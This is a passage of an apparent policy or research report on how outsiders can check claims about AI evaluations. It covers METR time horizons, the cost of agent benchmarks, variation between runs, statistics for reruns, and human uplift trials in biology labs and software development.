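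The score is a length of human working time, so METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the task under much the same conditions as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's score, called its time horizon, is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

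Timing people on tasks costs more as the tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) used 170 tasks, 14 of which took a person eight hours or more. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. It had human timings for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Having three people do each of the 31 tasks would take at least 744 hours of work. METR would also have to pay for failed attempts, which don't count towards the average.

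Models soon became too capable for this suite to measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the uncertainty partly to the small number of long tasks and to guesses about how long they take people. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

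On a 16-hour task, paying people to attempt it may cost more than running the AI. Six attempts by an agent at $6 an hour would cost $576 even if each took the full 16 hours, and METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. One attempt by an engineer would cost the same at $36 an hour, which is a low wage for the professionals METR hires.

A checker can find out whether a model completes the same tasks without new human timings, which matter only if the checker doubts the conversion from completed tasks to hours. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so an outsider can investigate some of those doubts without running a model or hiring anyone. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, did this with code written mostly by AI. Including failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic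 error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

The rate of progress was much less sensitive, and the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling all the human times would double every model's horizon but leave the growth from one model to the next unchanged. Errors that depended on task length would be a problem. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more data.

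### Running only part of the test

Shortening agent tests has saved much less than the 100- to 200-fold cut that researchers achieved with HELM. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents completed. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of agents that complete it. This is highest when p is one half and zero when all agents or none complete the task, since the task then can't distinguish between them.

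This rule removed 44–70% of the tasks. Hugging Face describes the saving as 2 to 3.5 times, but the percentages work out to 1.8 to 3.3 times. The saving in money could be different if the remaining tasks are longer or shorter than average. Hugging Face knows of no general method for shortening tests such as MLE-bench, in which the agent trains its own models.

Ndzomga tested the method and several alternatives on eight agent tests. With the best choice of tasks, the shortened tests ordered at least 90% of pairs of agents correctly on average, even when the agents used a harness that hadn't been used to choose the tasks. The shortened tests were much worse at predicting the actual scores. They predicted 90% of the variation in scores under the easiest conditions, but 65% with an unfamiliar harness. On Online Mind2Web, their predictions were worse than giving every agent the average score.

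A preserved ranking therefore does little to help a checker verify a developer's claim that its model scored 72%. The method also discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could complete. A new model's progress may show up mainly on those tasks, and a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability may depend on them entirely. A random selection of tasks is safer for checking such claims, especially if the developer publishes its result for each task.

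Even a ranking of models may hold for only one harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks were across harnesses. The reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 0.58. Ndzomga's result is compatible with this because it concerns combinations of a model and a harness. A short test can rank those combinations correctly even if a model that does well in one harness does badly in another.

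### Who can afford to check

Hugging Face argues that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. It estimates that testing six models on PaperBench three times each would cost more than $150,000, and that repeating all of HAL's original tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

These totals are for comparing many models, but checking a claim about one model costs much less. Three passes through PaperBench would cost about $29,000 at the prices above, and three passes through the seven HAL tests would cost about $2,400 for a typical agent. Most journalists and many university groups could not afford the PaperBench runs, but a government institute easily could. A small research group that already has the software working could afford the HAL runs.

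The price of a given level of performance has also fallen. On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 scored 78% for $87, while Opus 4.1 had scored 51% for $412. Part of the improvement came from a better harness. Larger token budgets can cancel out such savings, since a tenfold increase in tokens outweighs a fivefold fall in price.

Outside funding has made some of this work possible. HAL has grants from philanthropic funders including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI and Google provided credits for testing their models. Credits cover much of the computing cost, but the developer decides who receives them and for which models. A checker who relies on them may not be able to repeat a test if the developer stops providing them.

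Sharing results reduces duplicated spending. HAL publishes its complete transcripts, encrypted so that automated scrapers don't feed them into training data, and Hugging Face promotes a common format for such records. Other researchers can check the transcripts for errors at little cost, but they can't count a transcript as a second run, because everyone who reuses it relies on the same attempt.

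None of these measures replaces skilled staff. METR already has its own tasks, harnesses and human timings, yet in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. It said it had limited capacity and could not promise to cover every notable release.

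## Why the same agent scores differently each time

An agent rarely takes the same steps twice on a task, even when the test hasn't changed. A checker who reruns the test will usually get a different score, and has to work out whether the difference is more than chance variation.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B that diverged on the same task. The task came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and was to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs used temperature zero and began with the same 93 tokens. Then the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and the second looked through a whole directory, so the model got different text back in each run and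 based its next steps on that text. The first run put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and passed.

We can't tell from one pair of transcripts whether these few words decided the outcome, because the agent made many more choices afterwards in both runs. But early splits are normal. For DeepSWE-preview, another of the models, two runs of the same task typically first differed at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Unlike a model answering a question, an agent builds on what its environment returns as well as on its own words. The environment can vary too, for example when a website responds slowly or a service limits the number of requests.

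### 60,000 attempts at 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures. They ran each of these 12 configurations on the whole test ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation across a configuration's runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

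Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread in scores. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six pairings of model and harness and rose in the other four, though with ten runs each the rises could be chance. In one harness, the setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The researchers also calculated how often an agent solves a task on one try (pass@1), at least once in five tries (pass@5), and in all five tries (pass^5).

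| Agent | One try | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The last two columns are averages over every way of picking five of the ten runs. If an agent solved a task in 3 of its 10 runs, 92% of those picks include at least one success and none contains five successes.

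When DeepSWE-preview tries each task five times, it gets a mixture of successes and failures on about 37% of tasks. Mixed results aren't more common because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others never. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, mixed results would be much more common, since it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five tries and only 0.5% all five times.

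A checker has to use the same measure as the developer, and the right measure depends on the claim. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that users want an agent to solve a task without repeated requests, which favours the all-five figure. For a claim about misuse, the at-least-once figure may matter more, since someone who fails to break into a computer system can often try again.

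### Borderline tasks and stronger models

All three models in this experiment were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and none was among the strongest available. A stronger model could vary less on the same test, because a task it always solves adds nothing to the variance. But on harder tests, stronger models also have tasks they solve only some of the time. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

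An agent's overall score can barely change between runs even when its results on individual tests do. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one mid-range agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on 16. Its overall quality score, which also counts other aspects of the work, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked most of their models each question 64 times. They used GAIA, the web-search test that HAL also includes, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. They separated the variation in results between questions from the variation between attempts at the same question. On GAIA's hardest level, variation between attempts made up about 70% of the total for GPT-4o but 37%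 for GPT-5. They took this as a sign that GPT-5 was more reliable as well as more capable.

A checker can't tell from that percentage how far the score will move, though. GPT-4o solved so few of these questions (6.6%) that its score had little room to vary. Based on the paper's figures, the score from one run through the 26 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 points for GPT-5, which averaged 44.2%. GPT-5's score also varied more on FRAMES, where it scored 77% and GPT-4o with web search scored 64%. Some of this variation may come from the test itself, because a language model judged the answers and any attempt that took over 120 seconds counted as wrong.

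Repeat runs of more recent leading models are scarce. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4, and *AlphaEval* (2026) gives a confidence interval of ±1.83 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Both figures come from only three runs, too few to measure a spread well. With three runs, a measured standard deviation of 1.21 is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.6 to 7.6. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares two models on 50 tasks. Repeated attempts gave varying results on 18% of tasks for OpenAI's GPT-Sol and 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet, so a checker can't assume that a spread measured on one model applies to another.

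### When one run differs as much as another agent

Variation matters more when a test has only one task, because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents a program that predicts which US flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored each result by the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original program scored 0.715.

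In one study, six pairings of agent and model each ran a task 52 times. With ten runs excluded for breaking the task's data rules, the pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. Comparing two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each would have ranked the weaker one higher 28–44% of the time. Reliably detecting even the largest difference between two agents on the same model would have taken about 66 runs of each.

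Fewer runs are enough when the systems differ more. In *Business Arena* (2026), a long simulation in which models run a business, differences between models accounted for 65% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model for 35%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that every run that followed the rules improved on the original program. One run was enough to show that the agents helped, but not to show which agent helped most.

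### Smaller tests vary more

Agent tests are often small because each task costs so much to build and run. By the variance formula for question sets, the standard deviation of a score is proportional to 1/√N for N equally variable tasks. If it is 1.5 points on 500 tasks, then on 20 similar tasks it is

1.5 × √(500/20) = 7.5 points.

A single task is worth 5 points on such a test, so two identical runs could easily differ by two or three tasks.

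Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation by √k but multiplies the cost by k. Four runs of the 20 tasks reduce the standard deviation to about 3.8 points. Getting back to 1.5 points takes 25 runs, or 500 attempts, as many as one run of the larger test.

The formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent, which may be false if they rely on the same outside service. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one agent on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks were independent, the expected standard deviation at that average would be at most 4.7 points. The excess is small enough to be chance, but something may also have affected many tasks in the same run. Part of the spread came from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking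 criteria each time.

### Too few tasks or too few runs

As with question sets, running the same tasks again reduces the uncertainty caused by the agent's inconsistency, but not by the choice of tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues separate the two in a formula for n tasks with T attempts at each:

variance of the average = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the σ_w² term. On GAIA's hardest level, 64 attempts at each question reduced GPT-5's run-to-run standard deviation from 6 points to less than 1. The 95% confidence interval for its score still ran from 28% to 60%, because the level has only 26 questions and another 26 might have been easier or harder.

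METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar problem. The estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such an interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the runs, then working out the time horizon for each sample. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

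A rerun on the same tasks would probably give an estimate much closer to the original than this interval suggests. METR says that its intervals overstate the variation between runs, and it has some evidence from testing five earlier models on the same tasks with two sets of software. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes with one and 270 minutes with the other, although both intervals ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most, by about 35%, and the change of software may have caused part of that.

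If Opus 4.6 behaved similarly, a second result of 40 hours would need explaining even though it falls inside the published interval. The comparison isn't exact, because a few changed results on the longest tasks can move the estimate a lot for a model near the top of the test's range. Adding tasks narrows the interval more directly. When METR more than doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

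### What joint government tests found

Several governments have tested agents together to learn how to make the results more dependable. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the International Network's third such exercise. For the hacking tests, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 Intercode tasks. They started from a common set-up with ten attempts per task, then varied settings such as the temperature and the token limit.

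On Intercode, one model passed some attempts and failed others on 49% of the tasks, and the other model did so on 57%. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This roughly fits the square-root rule, by which averaging five runs cuts the run-to-run standard deviation by 55% and averaging ten cuts it by 68%. The confidence intervals were still wide after ten attempts.

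Repeating the tasks also didn't remove faults in the test. Both models failed one Intercode task on all ten attempts, and Seah and colleagues traced the failure to a test computer that probably couldn't download a file the task needed. In another task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A checker who reran these tasks with the same set-up could mistake the repeated failures for confirmation that the models lacked the ability.

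*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, which built their test software separately. Both institutes ran the same three models ten times on each of the same 12 scenarios, in which an agent had to do office or customer-service work without mishandling private data. They used the same scoring criteria and the same model as judge. Their harnesses, tools and limits on the number of steps or messages differed, as did the way the agent talked to a simulated user.

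The institutes calculated how often each model did everything correctly and safely, separately for the six scenarios from each country. The two institutes' rates agreed to within 5 percentage points in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, one model succeeded in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of South Korea's. With 60 runs on each side, chance would give that difference a standard deviation of at most 9 points, so the set-up probably contributed. The institutes also disagreed about which model met the most correctness criteria on the South Korean scenarios. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce across independently built software, even with the same scenarios. Using the developer's own harness would remove this source of disagreement, but not the run-to-run variation.

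### How large an error one rerun can catch

Suppose a developer's published score is the average of a runs and the checker's is the average of b runs. If σ is the standard deviation of one run, the smallest true difference that the checker can reliably detect is about

2.8 × σ × √(1/a + 1/b).

This follows from the method Bjarnason and colleagues use to decide how many runs a comparison needs. "Reliably" here means detecting the difference four times in five, while wrongly reporting a difference one time in 20 when there is none. The table applies the formula to tests with the same variation per task as in the 500-task example. The figures for 20 tasks are approximate.

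| Tasks | Standard deviation of one run | One run each | Developer one, checker ten | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 points | 5.9 points | 4.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 13 points | 10 points | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 30 points | 22 points | 9.4 points |

One rerun of a 500-task test would probably expose a score that was 10 points too high, but not one that was only 2 points too high. With 20 tasks, a rerun would usually miss even a 15-point error. More reruns by the checker can't fully solve this, because they don't reduce the chance variation in a score that the developer measured only once.

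A single rerun is also unlikely to catch a developer who runs a test ten times and publishes the best result. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.3 points on a 500-task test and roughly 12 points on a 20-task test. Both gaps are well below what one rerun can reliably detect.

A checker could make the opposite mistake by re-running only the tasks the developer's model passed. Some of those passes were lucky, so the success rate on them will fall even if the developer reported everything honestly. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, roughly a third of DeepSWE-preview's successes would fail on a second try. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* documents the same pattern in real records. Where repeats gave a different result, tasks with a recorded pass tended to score lower and those with a recorded failure higher, and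 the changes almost cancelled out across the whole test. The checker should therefore repeat the failures as well as the successes, or choose tasks at random. Both sides also need to agree before the rerun how large a gap counts as a disagreement.

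## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a group that may use AI or a control group that may not. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers judge everyone's success by the same criteria. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates, or their ratio. If 10% of the control group and 15% of the AI group succeed, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or 1.5-fold.

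Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more able or more motivated than people who don't. Apart from the AI, randomly assigned groups differ only by chance, and those differences shrink as the groups grow.

The result also depends on what the control group may use. Anthropic has compared its models with the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and found that some give the control group other software or access to human experts. Two trials of the same model on the same task can therefore produce different uplift figures and both be correct.

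### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of how AI affects novices' work in a biology laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. It scheduled 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course in using AI before being assigned to a group. After that, staff gave no technical help. Participants received a goal for each task and had to work out the method, materials and equipment themselves.

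The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core workflow, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which Active Site registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Both groups could search the internet, but Active Site blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

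| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The percentages in the last row represent four people with AI and five without, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. The largest gap was in growing cells. It narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

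After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered novices' success rate somewhat or more than doubled it, but it probably didn't triple it. This estimate deserves less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose the method after the trial. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but the same people account for many of those steps, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

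Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often couldn't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers choose the size of a trial by guessing each group's success rate in advance. Active Site's pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core workflow. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power.

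The tasks were much harder than that. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The main result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect that the planners expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it. To have 80% power, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, a trial needs roughly

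n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket adds up the variance of one person's result in each group, and the bottom line is the square of the difference between the two rates. At 156 hours per person, 860 people would need about 134,000 hours in the laboratory. Active Site tested only for an improvement, not for a change in either direction, and that choice would reduce the number to about 340 per group.

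Detecting larger effects takes far fewer people. A rise from 5% to 20% takes about 72 per group, close to the size of the original trial, and a five-fold rise, from 5% to 25%, takes about 46. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a five-fold uplift in a future repeat with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A second trial of the same size as the original would probably detect a five-fold uplift, but it would usually miss a rise from 5% to 10%.

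Chance also limits how well a repeat trial can check the original result. If the true success rate on the core workflow were 6% in both groups, the measured gap between them would have a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, so a faithful repeat could put the AI group 7 points ahead or behind. For growing cells, even if the true gap is exactly the 13.5 points that Active Site measured, a second trial of the same size would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

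A checker who reruns a question set can use the same questions, so the published error bars often overstate how far the score should move. But a new trial has new participants, so the difference between the two trials' results includes the uncertainty from choosing both groups.

### Could anyone run it again?

Some practitioners doubt that outsiders can repeat uplift trials. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said such a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run". But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the method as repeatable and commits the organisation to repeating it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a repeat, and some obstacles to repeating a trial are much harder to remove than others.

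The cost is high but not prohibitive. In an article for METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors puts the total at $1.9 million, or about $80 for each of the 23,868 hours scheduled across 153 participants. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 860 would cost about $10.7 million. The co-author says most of the costs are fixed, so the total should be lower.

LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million, according to the same article. Comparing the costs this way makes trials look slightly better than they should, because anyone who has a question set can reuse it at little cost, while each new trial needs thousands more hours from participants. The co-author replies that models now master most biology question sets within months, so the questions don't stay useful for long either.

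Skilled staff may be harder to find than money. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, designing and piloting tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants. A second trial could reuse much of this preparation but would still take eight weeks in the laboratory. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days, about half that time, as appropriate for most outside evaluations. An outsider on that schedule could not repeat the trial before a model's release.

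Participants also need a suitable laboratory, which rules out most journalists and small research groups, but not a university or a government institute. Active Site used a laboratory at biosafety level 2 of 4, which many universities have. It chose low-risk materials, and an ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a smaller trial of the same type by another team, a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

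Access to models without their usual safety filters depends on the developers. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped design and run Active Site's study, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders. For its own trial in 2024, OpenAI had similarly given the experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions without refusing. A checker who has to use the public versions would measure the combined effect of the model and its safeguards, which is useful to know but can't confirm or refute Active Site's figures.

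The models are a more serious problem. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and could switch between them. The AI group also received GPT-5 partway through the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. An exact repeat would need all of these models, introduced on the same schedule. Companies can also change a model without changing its name. While preparing a cybersecurity trial, one of the interviewees noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and give researchers access to saved copies. If developers have kept the 2025 versions, they could remove this obstacle by making them available.

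Researchers can repeat the trial with new people from a similar population, chosen by the same rules, just as doctors can repeat a drug trial with new patients. The original participants can't take part again because they are no longer novices after up to 156 hours of practice, but this matters little. Active Site accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and plenty of people still meet that condition.

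No checker can recreate the public's level of practice with AI in the summer of 2025. People who have used AI for another year or two may ask better questions and notice more mistakes. Several interviewees worried about this, and one pointed out that even the same people would perform differently six months later. Researchers can measure participants' experience with AI and account for it, though it's unclear how much it matters. Active Site found no significant evidence that earlier AI experience changed how much AI helped in the cell-growing task (P = 0.12), but a trial of this size would easily miss such an effect.

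As people become more familiar with AI, it also becomes harder to keep a control group from using it. Search engines and other everyday software increasingly include AI, and a participant can get a chatbot far more easily than a patient in a drug trial can get the drug. Active Site's precautions seem to have worked, though a later trial may need stricter ones. Only four of the 76 people in the control group reported any AI use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

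### An exact repeat and a new trial

Because the public has changed, a checker can only approximately repeat Active Site's trial, and only by using the old models. Active Site has promised a new trial with the same tasks and success criteria but current models, and the co-author writing for METR proposes to run one about every six months. A new team would have to say which success threshold it was using for producing the virus. Active Site lowered its threshold after the trial had ended, though before anyone involved in the analysis knew who was in which group.

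A new trial answers a more urgent question, but it is a poor check on the earlier trial's result. If a 2027 trial found that 20% of people completed the core workflow with AI and 5% without it, the difference from the 2025 result could mean that the models had improved, that people had become better at using them, or that the 2025 trial had missed a real effect by chance. The two results alone could not separate these explanations.

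Adding a third group that uses the preserved 2025 models would help. All three groups would come from the same population and have similar experience with AI, so a gap between the two AI groups would reflect the models. Comparing the old-model group with the control group would also be as close to an exact repeat as is still possible. The co-author notes that adding another model is straightforward once an organisation has recruited participants, although the extra group would still have to be large enough.

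There is already some reason to expect a different result from current models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), a study by the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, analyses participants' saved conversations and notebooks. It looks at the DNA task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

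The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill may have come from bad advice, because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift, but only running one can show whether better advice leads to more successes at the bench.

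### METR's second trial of software developers

METR has already tried to repeat an uplift trial, in software rather than biology. Its first trial ran from February to June 2025. According to Fortune, the trial involved 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from projects they were already working on. METR randomized tasks rather than people, so each developer did some tasks with AI and others without. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

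METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

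Some people refused to join a study that would require them to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI half. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose that AI halves the time for 40% of a developer's tasks and saves 5% on the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The average saving across all tasks is 23%. If the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes little difference, the measured saving will be 5%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the tasks that AI speeds up most never enter the trial. METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the speedup.

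Even for the ten returning developers, METR can't attribute the change from a slowdown to a speedup entirely to better AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour for the second trial, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and did other things while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The two intervals also overlap slightly, at between 2% and 9% more time.

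METR released the data, so outsiders can check the calculations. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outsider's reanalysis from March 2026, explains that METR adjusts for each developer's forecast of how long a task would take without AI. Developers made the forecasts before learning whether they could use AI. The adjustment makes long and short tasks easier to compare, but no reanalysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

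METR is considering several new designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but those tasks would be less realistic than the developers' own projects. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also prevent selective submission, but would probably make recruitment even harder.

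Active Site's trial was less exposed to this problem because its participants weren't already used to doing the work with AI, and Active Site assigned the tasks. Trials with professionals are likely to meet the same resistance that METR did once AI becomes part of those professionals' normal work.

### Small trials in developers' own reports

Some developers run uplift trials before releasing a model. These trials are much smaller than Active Site's, and participants usually write a plan instead of doing laboratory work. For Claude 4, Anthropic had groups of 8 to 10 people spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. As of July 2025, the institute listed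 no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a newer trial for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
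| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic also had a control group of six people who had only the internet, and the earlier trial had its own control group of 11. The people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but they still averaged well above 1.8 errors, the level below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable.

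Trials with groups this small can reliably detect only very large differences. With 12 people in one group and six in the other, the formula for comparing two averages gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. In the table, people with Opus 4.6 made more errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, which might reflect the models, the particular people or the conditions. Everyone had 16 hours to work, but the Opus 4.5 groups could spread those hours over four days and the other groups over three.

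In Anthropic's other trial, ten biologists, all with access to Mythos Preview, wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that none of the plans was both heavily improved by the model and likely to work. With only ten participants, this result leaves a lot of room for doubt. If one in ten such biologists could produce a workable plan with the model's help, the chance of seeing none in a group of ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

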